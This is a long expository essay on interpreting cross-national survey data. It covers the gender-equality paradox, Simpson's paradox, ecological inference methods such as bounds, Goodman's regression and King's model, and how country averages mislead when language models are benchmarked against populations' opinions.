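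Defenders usually attribute the gap to freedom. Marco Balducci, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *Fewer women choose natural and engineering sciences in more gender-equal countries*, suggests that young people in gender-equal societies "may be freer to choose according to their individual inclinations". If women's and men's inclinations already differ, more freedom would widen the gap. This is a claim about why individuals choose as they do, but the evidence for it is a correlation between countries.

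Part of the argument has been about how to measure the gap. Richardson and colleagues (2020) objected that Stoet and Geary had not used the standard statistic, women's share of STEM degrees. Stoet and Geary replied in *The Gender-Equality Paradox Is Part of a Bigger Phenomenon* that a measure should adjust for how many women and men go to college, which varies between countries. Suppose 600 women and 400 men graduate, and 120 of each take STEM degrees. Women then have half the STEM degrees, but only 20% of the women chose STEM, compared with 30% of the men. Both figures are correct, but the adjusted one seems better suited to a question about what women and men choose.

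The wider evidence is mixed. Herlitz and colleagues reviewed 54 articles and ran new analyses on 27 meta-analyses and large studies. According to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox* (2024), sex differences in personality, verbal ability, episodic memory and negative emotions are larger where living conditions are better, while those in sexual behaviour, partner preferences and mathematics are smaller. The blog post introduces this as proof that "the paradox is real", which is a generous reading given that several of the gaps shrink.

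### Comparing Sweden with Norway instead of Iran

Berggren and Bergh (2025) accept in *Simpson's gender-equality paradox* that the gaps are often larger in more equal countries, but they doubt that equality is the reason. Mathias Berggren says in Uppsala University's *Western standards behind the gender-equality paradox* (2025) that he became suspicious when he noticed that all the more gender-equal countries were Western. A correlation across the whole world might therefore reflect something else that Western countries have in common.

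Berggren and Bergh reanalysed the data behind several of the main studies, together with some new data, covering millions of people in over 130 countries. Asterisk's *The gender equality paradox that wasn't* describes how they sorted countries into seven cultural clusters. Two are Western, one Germanic and Protestant and the other Catholic. The other five are Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, Orthodox Europe and the Muslim countries of the Middle East. They then tested whether more equal countries had larger gender gaps than other countries in the same cluster. The relation was no longer statistically significant in six datasets, and in one it changed direction. They also split the Germanic and Protestant cluster into five language regions. Within that cluster, the three personality datasets showed large negative correlations, meaning that more equal countries had smaller gaps.

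This is Simpson's paradox with countries as the units at both stages. The calculation within each cluster still uses one figure per country, so even a perfect analysis of this kind would not show how individuals respond to living in a more equal society.

A relation that loses statistical significance may still be real, because the countries within one cluster are few and have similar levels of equality, which makes a relation harder to detect. Pearl's question of whether to adjust also applies here. If a region's history affected both its gender equality and its gender gaps, region is a confounder and the adjustment is right. But if equality is part of what changed the culture of Western countries, adjusting for region removes some of the effect being estimated.

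Berggren and Bergh also found that any variable that is higher in the West seems to predict the gaps about as well as gender equality does. According to Asterisk, even cold weather does. If temperature predicts the gaps about as well as equality, the correlation with equality can't be good evidence that equality causes them.

Data quality is another possible explanation. Psychologists developed many of the questionnaires in Western countries, where answers to related questions tend to be more consistent. Berggren's example is the statement "I tend to vote for liberal politicians", which may say something about personality in Sweden but much less in a country with limited voting rights. Noisy answers make a gap look smaller, because researchers usually divide the gap by the spread of individual scores, and noise adds to that spread. If $\rho$ is the reliability of a scale, the fraction of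 the variance in its scores that is not noise, then

$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho}$$

If two countries both have a true gender gap of .50, but the answers have a reliability of .81 in one and .49 in the other, the observed gaps would be .45 and .35. If the more reliable answers come from the more equal country, the gender gap will look larger there, creating an apparent paradox from differences in reliability alone. Asterisk reports that controlling for data quality alone reduced the relation between equality and gender gaps by 80% on average.

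Following the same countries over time avoids many of these problems, since Sweden's language and religious history, for example, barely change in a decade. Fors Connolly, Goossen and Hjerm (2020) tracked personal values in 32 European countries from 2002 to 2016. By Asterisk's account, gaps did not widen as equality rose, and where the two were related, gaps narrowed. Fourteen years may be too short for some effects to appear, but this tests the causal claim better than another comparison of countries at a single point in time. Other researchers have turned to experiments. *Partner preferences for resources adapt to income and gender economic inequality* (2026) cites Berggren and Bergh as a reason to manipulate inequality and income directly.

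Recent research still finds larger gender gaps in richer countries. Napp (2026), in *Gender differences in attitudes toward academic effort and boys’ underachievement*, used answers from over 750,000 fifteen-year-olds in 61 countries on whether trying hard at school is important. Girls agreed more strongly than boys in every country, by 0.05 standard deviations in Korea and 0.36 in Norway, and the gap had a correlation of .55 with an index of students' economic, social and cultural status. The result held when Napp allowed for similarity between neighbouring countries. The average gap was 0.28 in both the Nordic countries and the Middle East and Central Asia, so large gaps are not confined to the West. The gap was also larger where people more strongly associate careers with men and family with women. This fits Napp's tentative explanation, that gender norms contribute to the gap, better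 than the idea that freedom from those norms widens it.

### Gaps as difference scores

Ville-Juhani Ilmarinen and Jan-Erik Lönnqvist (2024) object to using the gap as a measure. It is a difference score, one average minus another, so it can widen in several ways. They reexamined three large datasets, looking at women's and men's averages separately. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *New study challenges the gender-equality paradox*, reports that one dataset covered attitudes to science among up to 396,470 students in 61 countries, and another covered economic preferences among about 74,000 people in 75 countries.

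Three variables on which the gap was wider in more equal countries turned out to have little else in common:

| Variable | Correlation of men's or boys' average with gender equality | Correlation of women's or girls' average with gender equality |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in science | .14 | −.29 |
| Patience | .58 | .53 |
| Trust | −.06 | .09 |

Girls were less confident about science in more equal countries, while boys' confidence had no clear relation to equality. Both men and women were more patient in more equal countries, and the gap between more and less equal countries was slightly larger for men. The correlation between trust and equality was not distinguishable from zero for either sex. An explanation in which equality frees women and men to differ does not obviously fit the patience result, since patience was higher for both in more equal countries.

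Subtracting one average from the other can also make a small divergence look large. Let $r_M$ and $r_W$ be the correlations of men's and women's averages with equality, and $r_{MW}$ the correlation between men's averages and women's averages. If both sets of averages are equally spread out, the correlation of the gap with equality is

$$r_{\text{gap}} = \frac{r_M - r_W}{\sqrt{2(1-r_{MW})}}$$

Countries with trusting men usually have trusting women too, so $r_{MW}$ is .93 and the denominator is only about .37. Putting in the figures for trust gives $(-.06-.09)/.37$, or about −.4. That is a respectable correlation in cross-national research, but it comes from two averages that each have almost no relation to equality. The subtraction removes nearly all the variation in trust between countries, and the correlation describes the small part that remains.

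The −.4 accurately describes how closely the gaps follow equality, and the difference between men's and women's slopes for trust is larger than chance would easily produce. But the figure does not measure how far women and men diverge. The title of University of Helsinki's *Refuting the gender-equality paradox* goes too far, because several gaps did widen, even though the reanalysis found no trait on which men's and women's averages clearly moved in opposite directions. The results do undermine the idea of one phenomenon with one cause.

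### When the mix of countries changes

Pooling can also mislead about change over time. Suppose acceptance rises by 3 points in both countries of the invented survey, to 31% in A and 65% in B, while A's population doubles and B's stays the same. Pooled acceptance falls from 45% to 42%, even though it rose in each country, because a larger share of people now live in A, where acceptance is lower.

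Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, found a milder version of Simpson's paradox in real data. They combined the World Values Survey and the European Values Study for 78 countries, which are home to over 86% of the world's adults. Their measure averages answers to three questions about whether women have an equal right to paid work, whether university matters as much for girls as for boys, and whether women make equally good political leaders. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores indicating more support for equality.

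| | 1995 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average country, each counted once | 52.1 | 62.5 |
| Average adult in the world | 52.7 | 55.2 |
| Average adult, if each country had kept its 1995 share of the population | 52.7 | 57.0 |

The average country moved by more than 10 points and the average adult by 2.5. Someone who wanted a model to match average human opinion, as Liu and colleagues propose, would have to choose between 62.5 and 55.2 on these questions, and the choice can't be settled from the survey answers.

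To see how much population growth contributed, write the world average as the sum of each country's average $m_j$ times its population share $w_j$. The change over the period then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta\Big(\sum_j w_j m_j\Big) = \sum_j w_j^{1995}\,\Delta m_j + \sum_j \Delta w_j\, m_j^{2022}$$

The first part is the change expected with fixed population shares, a rise of 4.3 points. The second is the effect of changing population shares, a fall of 1.8 points, which leaves the observed rise of 2.5. Countries with less support for equality in 1995 generally had faster population growth. Africa's share of the world's population grew from 12.7% to 18.0% over these years, while the share of Europe and North America shrank from 20.6% to 16.9%.

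Population growth explains only part of the stall. Even if countries' population shares had stayed fixed, the average adult would have moved by 4.3 points, compared with 10.4 for the average country. Most of the difference between the two trends arises because opinion changed less in the more populous countries, and support fell in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The estimates for 2022 are uncertain by about two points in either direction. The typical country had only three surveys in 27 years, so a statistical model filled in most of the years. Akaliyski and colleagues had data from just four countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

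They also examined whether births might explain the population growth, and here they analyzed differences across and within countries separately instead of inferring one from the other. Among 14,283 women in their forties in 101 countries, those in less egalitarian countries had more children, and so did women who were less egalitarian than their compatriots. After adjustment for age, education, income, town size and religiosity, the relation within countries was less than half as strong but still clear. The relation across countries fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

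## What published country totals can and cannot reveal about individuals

Akaliyski and colleagues could separate differences within countries from differences between them because they had each woman's answers. Many published tables contain only totals. They may list the share of a country's people who are religious and the share who accept some practice, but not how many of the religious people accept it. Ecological inference means estimating such missing numbers from the totals. Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades because ballots are secret. They know how many votes each candidate got in an area and how many of its residents are Black, but not how the Black residents voted.

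The invented two-country survey that illustrated Simpson's paradox is a convenient test because we know the true answers. Suppose a researcher has only the totals for each country, which has 1,000 respondents. In country A, 80% are religious and 28% accept the practice. In country B, 20% are religious and 62% accept it. The researcher wants to know what share of religious people and what share of non-religious people accept the practice in the two countries combined. The true answers are 38% and 52%, respectively.

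### What the totals rule out

Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out in 1953 that totals limit the possible answers even without assumptions about how people behave. In country A, 280 people accept the practice and 200 people are non-religious. If all 200 accept it, the other 80 who accept it must be religious, which is 10% of the 800 religious people. If all 280 are religious, the figure is 35%. The share of religious people who accept the practice must therefore lie between 10% and 35%.

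In general, let $X$ be the share of a country that is religious, $T$ the share that accepts the practice, $p$ the acceptance rate among religious people and $q$ the rate among everyone else. The total has to add up:

$$T = pX + q(1-X)$$

Since $q$ can't be below 0 or above 1, $p$ has to satisfy

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{T-(1-X)}{X}\right) \;\le\; p \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{T}{X}\right)$$

This is the method of bounds. For the two countries it gives:

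| | Religious people who accept | Non-religious people who accept |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10% to 35% | 0% to 100% |
| Country B | 0% to 100% | 52.5% to 77.5% |
| Both countries | 8% to 48% | 42% to 82% |

Each country's totals provide some information about its larger group but none about its smaller one. They are still more informative than the combined totals, which show only that 1,000 of 2,000 people are religious and 900 accept the practice. From those figures alone, the share of religious people who accept it could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

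The bounds also do not establish which group is more accepting. Across both countries, religious people could be anywhere from 74 points less accepting than non-religious people to 6 points more accepting. They are actually 14 points less accepting. Within country A alone, the range is from 90 points less to 35 points more.

Bounds on a group's views are narrow enough to be useful when nearly everyone in a country belongs to that group. If 98% of a country is religious and 10% of its people accept a practice, acceptance among religious people must be between 8.2% and 10.2%. But that range is for one very religious country, and religious people elsewhere may think differently.

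### Goodman's regression

A researcher who wants a single estimate needs an assumption. The statistician Leo Goodman proposed the most common method in 1953. The researcher plots each country as a point, with the share who are religious on the horizontal axis and the share who accept the practice on the vertical axis, then fits a straight line and extends it to 0% and 100% religious. The line's height at 100% is the estimated share of religious people who accept the practice, and its height at 0% is the estimate for everyone else.

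For the two countries, the slope is $(28-62)/(80-20)$, or about −0.57. The line predicts 17% acceptance in a fully religious population and 73% in a fully nonreligious one, while the true figures for religious and nonreligious people across both countries are 38% and 52%. The method therefore estimates that religious people are 57 points less accepting, when the real difference is 14 points. But within each country, religious people are 10 points more accepting.

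The error comes from assuming that each group has the same acceptance rate everywhere, which is known as the constancy assumption in Goodman's regression. In the invented survey, both groups are 40 points less accepting in A than in B. The regression cannot represent that difference, so it attributes the whole gap between the countries to their different shares of religious people.

The researcher could not detect the error from the bounds, because the estimates of 17% and 73% lie inside them for both groups in both countries. The fit of the line would not reveal it either. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* points out that if the rates are constant, two areas determine them exactly and the regression fits perfectly. But a line through two points also fits perfectly when the rates vary.

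Goodman's regression sometimes produces impossible estimates, which at least show the researcher that something is wrong. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, describes a 1994 federal court case about Ohio's legislative districts in which an expert witness used a version of the method to estimate Black support for Black Democrats running against white Republicans. Of the 23 estimates, 13 were above 100%, and one was 111%. King blames the users more than Goodman, who had advised against the method where its assumptions fail, and suggests the name "Goodman's regression when Goodman's assumptions are not met". Shively (1969) noted in an early article on these methods that a ten-point error does just as much harm when the estimate stays between 0% and 100%.

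According to Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, the method allows rates to vary from place to place as long as the variation is unrelated to the group's share of the population and to the size of the place. Their example is the 1968 presidential election, when the segregationist George Wallace ran as a third-party candidate. In South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties with more Black residents, and extending that trend to an all-Black county suggests, correctly, that Black voters did not support him. In North Carolina, he did better in counties with more Black residents, yet in a survey of the southern states, only 0.3% of Black voters reported voting for him. The North Carolina trend was misleading because white voters in those counties had turned to Wallace more than white voters elsewhere.

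A country-level analysis of religion and values could easily go wrong in the same way. If living among religious people makes non-religious people less accepting too, acceptance rates within the groups depend on the country's religious share, and the regression will exaggerate the difference between religious and non-religious people.

### The same totals under the opposite assumption

David Freedman and colleagues proposed the neighbourhood model in 1991 as a rival to Goodman's, partly to show how much his result depends on its assumption. They assumed that both groups in any one area behave alike. In the invented survey, 28% of both religious and non-religious people in A would then accept the practice, as would 62% of both in B. Since 80% of religious respondents live in A, the model's estimate for them is $0.8\times28+0.2\times62$, or about 35%.

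| | Religious people who accept | Non-religious people who accept | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 38% | 52% | −14 |
| Method of bounds | 8% to 48% | 42% to 82% | −74 to +6 |
| Goodman's regression | 17% | 73% | −57 |
| Neighbourhood model | 35% | 55% | −20 |

The neighbourhood model does much better here, but only because the invented difference within each country is small. King objects that the model's assumption is absurd for American elections, where decades of surveys show that Black and white voters differ. Both models reproduce the totals perfectly, so we can't tell from the totals which is closer to the truth.

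Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, show that the two estimates always have a fixed relation. If $\gamma$ is the between-area share of the variation in group membership, then

$$D_{\text{neighbourhood}} = \gamma\, D_{\text{Goodman}}$$

where $D$ is the estimated difference between the groups. In the invented survey $\gamma$ is .36, and .36 times −57 is −20. When countries have a similar religious make-up, $\gamma$ is small and the two estimates are far apart, so the choice of assumption largely determines the answer.

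### King's method and the dispute over it

King tried to learn more from the totals by combining the bounds with a statistical model. For any one area, the pairs of rates that satisfy the equation $T = pX + q(1-X)$ lie on a straight line. In country A, the line runs from $p=10\%$, $q=100\%$ to $p=35\%$, $q=0\%$. King assumed that the true pairs for all areas come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no rate falls below 0% or above 100%. He found the distribution that best fits all the lines, then used it to estimate which part of each area's line is most plausible. The overall estimate is the average across areas, weighted by the size of the group. King compared this method to a medical scan, which reconstructs the inside of a body from X-rays taken at many angles.

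Two countries are too few to estimate the distribution, which has five unknowns (two averages, two spreads and a correlation), but they can show how an estimate could go wrong. The lines for A and B cross at 17% and 73%, which is Goodman's answer, and a distribution packed tightly around that point would fit both countries perfectly. The true pairs, 30% and 20% in A and 70% and 60% in B, are on the same lines but far from the crossing.

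King tested the method on real data with known answers, such as voter registration by race in 275 southern counties and poverty by sex in South Carolina. He reported that it "works in practice", even where older methods give impossible results. He also acknowledged that no method can be accurate every time, and provided diagnostics and extensions for data that violate the assumptions.

In a 1998 review, Freedman and three colleagues said that King's estimates were far from the truth in their test data and similar to those of ordinary ecological regression, while the neighbourhood model was more accurate. They also objected that the diagnostics did not separate probable successes from probable failures. This objection is more serious, because someone who has only totals cannot check the estimates against the truth and must rely on the diagnostics. In *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*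 (1999), King replied that the reviewers had misrepresented or misunderstood the earlier literature, the method and their own results, and had refused to share their data and software.

Later work favours King's critics on the central assumption. Kuriwaki and McCartan rewrite King's basic model as a regression and find that it "makes the same strong assumption as Goodman's", because it draws an area's rates independently of its make-up. They also credit King with keeping every estimate within its bounds, which often makes the results more accurate when there are few areas, provided the assumption roughly holds.

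They also tested the methods on North Carolina's voter file, which records the race and party registration of about 5.1 million people. Using only totals for 2,465 precincts, they estimated what share of each race was registered as Democrats. The true gap between Black and white voters is 54 points (74% against 20%), but King's method estimated a gap of 72 points. It overestimated Democratic registration among Black voters and underestimated it among white voters, probably because Black voters in mostly Black precincts differ from Black voters elsewhere and strongly influence the estimate.

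King has since worked on ranges as well as single estimates. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* (2020), which King wrote with Wenxin Jiang and others, allows a group's rate to change with its share of the population and tests this method on 8,430 data sets with known answers. In the 88% that satisfied a rule for using the method, the ranges were about 44% narrower than Duncan and Davis's and still contained the true value about 99% of the time. Such ranges seem preferable to a precise estimate that may be badly wrong, though surveys of moral values may not resemble the test data.

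### When estimates from totals work

Estimates from totals are most accurate when a group makes up close to 0% or 100% of the population in many areas, because the line then needs little extension. North Carolina has 17 precincts that are over 90% Black, but none that is more than 27% Hispanic. Among the older methods, ordinary regression gave estimates for Hispanic voters that were too low, and King's method gave estimates that were too high. Religion may be one of the easier cases across countries, since some populations are almost entirely religious. Estimating differences between the sexes is close to hopeless, because nearly every country is about half female.

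Researchers can adjust for factors that affect both a group's share of the population and its opinions. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that this gives the right answer if, among places that match on those factors, the rate at which each group holds an opinion does not depend on the make-up of the population. In North Carolina, adjusting for education, age, income and distance from a city brought the estimated gap about six points closer to the truth, but the estimate was still too large.

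However, adjusting for other variables leaves less variation to estimate from. In the Wallace example, the share of a county's people who were enslaved in 1860 would be a sensible control, but it predicts the Black share of the population so well that little variation remains. This problem is worse for countries than for precincts, because a study of values has perhaps 60 to 90 countries instead of thousands of precincts, and the histories that shaped countries' laws and customs also shaped how religious they are.

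Elzayn and colleagues take a more modest approach that requires only the direction of a relation. Suppose the researcher learns that, on average, religious people are more accepting than non-religious people in the same country. The overall difference then can't be below the neighbourhood model's −20, which narrows the range from between −74 and +6 to between −20 and +6. A sample of individuals that is too small or unrepresentative to answer the main question may still be enough to establish that direction.

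Guessing the direction is risky. In their own application, to Covid-19 vaccination in American counties, they assume that local conditions reinforce the difference between the parties: Republicans are less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats in the same county, and people of either party are less likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties. About a million health records supported this assumption, which put the vaccination rate at 61–81% for Democrats and 33–56% for Republicans. In the invented survey, the same assumption would put the difference between −57 and −20, which excludes the true value of −14, because religious people there are more accepting than their compatriots but people in the more religious country are less accepting.

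### Benchmarks made of totals

Many AI benchmarks store survey data as country totals. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early one, GlobalOpinionQA, built from 2,203 questions in the Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey. Each row in the file Anthropic released gives a question, its answer options, the source survey and the percentage of people in each country who chose each option, with no rows for individual respondents.

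To score a model against a country, Durmus and colleagues compare the two sets of percentages for one question, then average over all $n$ questions:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} \text{Sim}\big(P_{\text{model}}(q),\,P_{\text{country}}(q)\big)$$

They acknowledge in a footnote that averaging people's answers within a country hides how much those people differ. Like the shares that Liu and colleagues keep, though, the percentages preserve the disagreement on each question and lose only which answers came from the same person. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) still scores models this way, ranking 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey by how closely a model's answer percentages match theirs.

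Suppose two simulated populations of 1,000 for country B each have 200 religious people and 620 people who accept the practice, but every religious person accepts it in the first and none does in the second. Both would get a perfect score on both questions, so populations with perfect scores can differ by the full width of the bounds, from 0% to 100%. More questions make this worse. Ten yes-or-no questions have only ten shares to match, but people can combine the answers in 1,024 ways. A model could match all ten shares using combinations that hardly any real person holds.

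Researchers often ask the model each question separately, so it produces no combinations of answers. Anyone who then builds simulated people by drawing each answer independently from a country's percentages unintentionally adopts the neighbourhood model's assumption that religious and non-religious people in that country accept the practice equally often.

Asking a model to play a particular person tends to produce the opposite error. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents. The simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. On one survey, they then adjusted the answers so that the overall percentages for every question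 matched the human ones. The correlations were still 1.54 times as strong as real people's for Qwen and 2.43 times for Gemma, so matching the overall percentages does not correct the correlations between answers. Drawing each answer independently from the percentages for the respondent's party, without a language model, gave correlations about half as strong as real people's. These surveys are all American, so the size of the error may be different elsewhere.

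Evidence from the World Values Survey is weaker. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer like ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. A version trained on Reddit posts from each group came closer to the human percentages than a version given a description of the group. But its pattern of correlations between questions was less like the human one (.09, against .16 for the description). Two random halves of the human sample agreed at .999. Because the model answered each question separately, Williams and colleagues had to calculate the correlations across the ten groups' averages, which makes them ecological correlations. The comparison therefore shows that a model can match human percentages well while poorly matching how answers vary together across groups, but it doesn't show how answers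 combine within a person.

### What individual records add

Most of these questions don't require ecological inference, because individual records are available. The World Values Survey publishes its respondents' anonymised answers, so anyone can count how many religious respondents in a country accept divorce. In the invented country A, a simple random sample of 1,000 people would give an estimated difference between religious and non-religious people of 10 points, give or take about 6. With only the totals from the same 1,000 interviews, the difference could be anywhere from −90 to +35 points.

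Individual records also allow a stricter test of a model. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) scored simulated respondents on several features of a human survey at once, including how the answers relate to each other. The best language model scored .813 and the median was .695. A copula, a standard statistical tool that learns how answers go together separately from how common each one is, scored .824 after learning from other respondents' records. Its lead is within the margin of error, but a simple method with access to individual answers still did as well as the best language model.

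The shares are still useful when a model is compared with people one at a time. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) states in its full title that such changes "can worsen distributional fit". Surveys that interview the same people twice also make it possible to check whether simulated answers are as consistent as real ones. Bang and colleagues found that common fixes for a model's overly tidy opinions, such as making its output more random, worked mainly by adding noise. After these fixes, the answers of people simulated with Qwen had only 33–59% of the consistency that real people showed over ten days.

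Some pairs of answers were never recorded for the same person. GlobalOpinionQA includes questions from both Pew and the World Values Survey, but the two organisations interviewed different people. Their separate percentages cannot show whether Egyptians who gave one answer to Pew would also give a certain answer to the World Values Survey. Unless a third survey asked both questions, a researcher can only calculate bounds on the share of people who would give both answers, or assume how the answers are related.

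## Attributing a country's average to its people

A country average can mislead even when nobody calculates a correlation. For example, someone who reads that Jordanians on average disapprove of divorce might assume that a Jordanian they meet disapproves too. AI researchers risk the same mistake when they give a model a user's nationality and then score its reply against the national average.

How often the assumption fails depends largely on the share of the variation in answers that lies between countries. This share runs from 0, where knowing a person's country doesn't help predict their answer, to 1, where it fully determines their answer.

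### Which answers vary most by country

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed three data sets covering about 169,000 people: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for measuring culture as something the members of a society share.

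*Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) provides the best recent estimates for individual topics. It uses data from 87,882 people in 59 countries to calculate how much of the variation in each of 243 World Values Survey variables lies between countries. Twenty English-speaking graduates sorted the questions into topics. The between-country share averaged 31% for questions about sexuality, 26% for religion, 17% for both corruption and migration, 13% for the economy, and 9% for science and technology. No question reached 50%, so answers always varied more within countries than between them.

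Earlier estimates of how much of the variation in values culture explains ranged from 2% to 36%. They may differ largely because researchers asked about different things. The Inglehart–Welzel map uses questions about God and abortion, the kind that separate countries most. A map based on views about science would probably place countries closer together.

More general measures of morality vary less by country than attitudes to sex or religion. *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality* reports country-level shares for four measures in 67 countries. The highest was 12.3%, for moral identity (how much being moral matters to someone's sense of self), and the lowest about 4.4%, for the moral circle (how widely a person extends moral concern). The share of .10 in this report's invented examples is therefore realistic for some moral questions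 and much too low for others.

A low share can arise because people disagree to about the same extent in every country, or because they agree everywhere. Palikot and colleagues found an extremely low share for the importance of family, which people value in all the countries studied. Anyone who assumes that a particular Egyptian cares about family will nearly always be right, but the same assumption about a Swede would be right just as often.

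Noise in the answers also lowers the country share. If a respondent is tired or misreads a question, the error adds to the differences between individuals but mostly averages out over a thousand people. If the country share is .10 and noise makes up half of all the variation in an answer, the share for people's actual views would be .10/.50, or .20. The study of 67 countries assumes that its survey method inflated the individual part in a similar way. Errors common to a whole country, such as a habit of choosing extreme answers, would instead inflate the country part, though Fischer and Schwartz ruled out response styles as an explanation for their own results.

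The share also depends on which countries are in the sample. When Palikot and colleagues added the European Values Study, which contributes many more Western countries, the new shares for the same questions correlated at only .60 with the original ones.

### Turning a share into an error rate

If a question has a between-country share of variance of .10 and a total variance of 1, the country averages have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{.10}$, or .316, and the answers of people in the same country have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{.90}$, or .949. If one country's average is one between-country standard deviation above the overall mean and another's is one below, the two averages differ by .632.

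Now pick one person at random from each. The person from the higher country scores .632 more on average, but the difference between two such people has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{.90+.90}$, or 1.342. If the answers in each country follow a bell curve, the chance that the person from the higher country has the higher score is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{.632}{1.342}\right) = \Phi(.471) \approx .68$$

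where $\Phi$ is the fraction of a standard bell curve below a given point. In nearly a third of such pairs, the person from the "lower" country has the higher score. For any between-country share $\eta^2$, the same steps give

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\eta^2}{1-\eta^2}}\right)$$

These two countries are quite far apart. If a researcher picks the two countries at random as well, and country averages also follow a bell curve, the chance falls to

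$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin \eta$$

which is about 60% for a share of .10. The table applies both formulas to the estimated shares.

| Topic | Between-country share | Pairs in the expected order, countries one standard deviation above and below the mean | Pairs in the expected order, two random countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 83% | 69% |
| Religion | 26% | 80% | 67% |
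| Corruption or migration | 17% | 74% | 64% |
| Moral identity | 12.3% | 70% | 61% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 67% | 60% |
| Moral circle | 4.4% | 62% | 57% |

A coin flip would be right 50% of the time. Even for sexuality, where countries differ most, guessing from country averages is wrong for about three in ten pairs of people from randomly chosen countries. These figures are approximate because real survey answers don't follow a bell curve, and many pairs would tie on a ten-point scale.

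Yes-or-no questions show how a large gap between countries can go with a small share. In the invented survey used earlier, 28% of people in country A accept a practice and 62% in country B do. The two averages are each .17 away from the overall figure of .45, so the between-country share is

$$\frac{.17^2}{.45\times .55} = \frac{.0289}{.2475} \approx .12$$

Even with a gap as large as 34 percentage points, 88% of the variation is within the countries. If one person is chosen at random from each country, there is a 45% chance that only the person from B accepts the practice, an 11% chance that only the person from A does, and a 45% chance that they agree (the figures are rounded).

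### What the average adds to a prediction

When we know only a person's country, it is reasonable to use the country's average as a guess at their answer, because that guess has the smallest expected squared error. Ignoring the average would mean making the same guess for a Swede and a Jordanian, even on questions where the two countries differ greatly.

Knowing a person's country improves a prediction of their answer only slightly when the share of variance between countries, $\eta^2$, is low. Without the country, the typical error equals the standard deviation of all the answers. Knowing the country multiplies that error by $\sqrt{1-\eta^2}$, so a share of .10 removes about 5% of it. If answers on a scale from 1 to 10 have a standard deviation of 3 points, the typical error falls from 3.00 to 2.85 points. For the moral circle, the reduction is about 2%. For sexuality it is 17%, which would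 lower the error to 2.49 points. At a share of .10, knowing a person's country helps as much as knowing any other fact about them that has a correlation of .32 with the answer.

For a yes-or-no question, the gain from knowing someone's country also depends on whether the majority view differs between countries. Someone who guesses each country's majority view in A and B will be correct for about 67% of people, compared with 55% for someone who doesn't know which country each person lives in. If acceptance is instead 10% in one country and 40% in another, the between-country share is again .12, but the majority in both countries rejects the practice. The best guess is then the same for everyone, and it is correct for 75% of people whether or not their country is known.

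The defence is much stronger for predictions about groups. Suppose the share is .10 and the task is to predict the average answer of 100 random people from one country. Their personal differences mostly cancel out, leaving a variance of .90/100, or .009, around the country average. Without knowing the country, the variance is .10 + .009, or .109. Knowing the country cuts the typical error from .330 to .095, a reduction of 71%. A company therefore has good reason to use Jordanian survey data to predict how its users in Jordan will react on average, though the data are little help in predicting how any one user will react.

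The errors also fall on the same people each time. Any system that relies on the national average will guess wrong about someone who disagrees with most of their compatriots, and a larger national sample won't change that.

### Country and closeness to a model

*People Are Not Just Their Countries*, by a team at Ghent University, applies the question to language models. It uses answers from 50,116 people in the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers put 47 of the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They asked each question 20 times and kept each model's most common answer. They then left out eight questions that at least one model would not answer.

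Each respondent then received an alignment score for each model. If person $p$ gives the answer $a_{p,q}$ to question $q$, model $m$ gives $a_{m,q}$, and the question has $R_q$ answer options, the score for that question is

$$A_{p,m,q} = 1 - \frac{|a_{p,q}-a_{m,q}|}{R_q}$$

The overall score is the average across questions. Unlike in most of the country comparisons described so far, the researchers scored every person before looking at countries.

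The share of variation in these scores explained by country alone ranged from 7.3% for Mistral Large to 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and was between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula from the previous example shows how often a person from a country one standard deviation above the mean would score higher than a person from a country one standard deviation below it. The person from the country closer to the model would have the higher score in 65% of pairs for Mistral Large and 81% for Claude Opus 4.6.

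These percentages describe how close people are to a model, not between-country shares of values, and people can be equally close to a model while disagreeing with each other. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, a person who answers 1 and a person who answers 5 both score .60. Two countries on opposite sides of the model could therefore have the same average score. This may partly explain Mistral Large's low figure, since it tended to choose the middle of the scale, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so too and its figure was not unusually low. Averaging over dozens of questions also removes some of the noise in a person's answers, which tends to make country look more important than it would on a single question.

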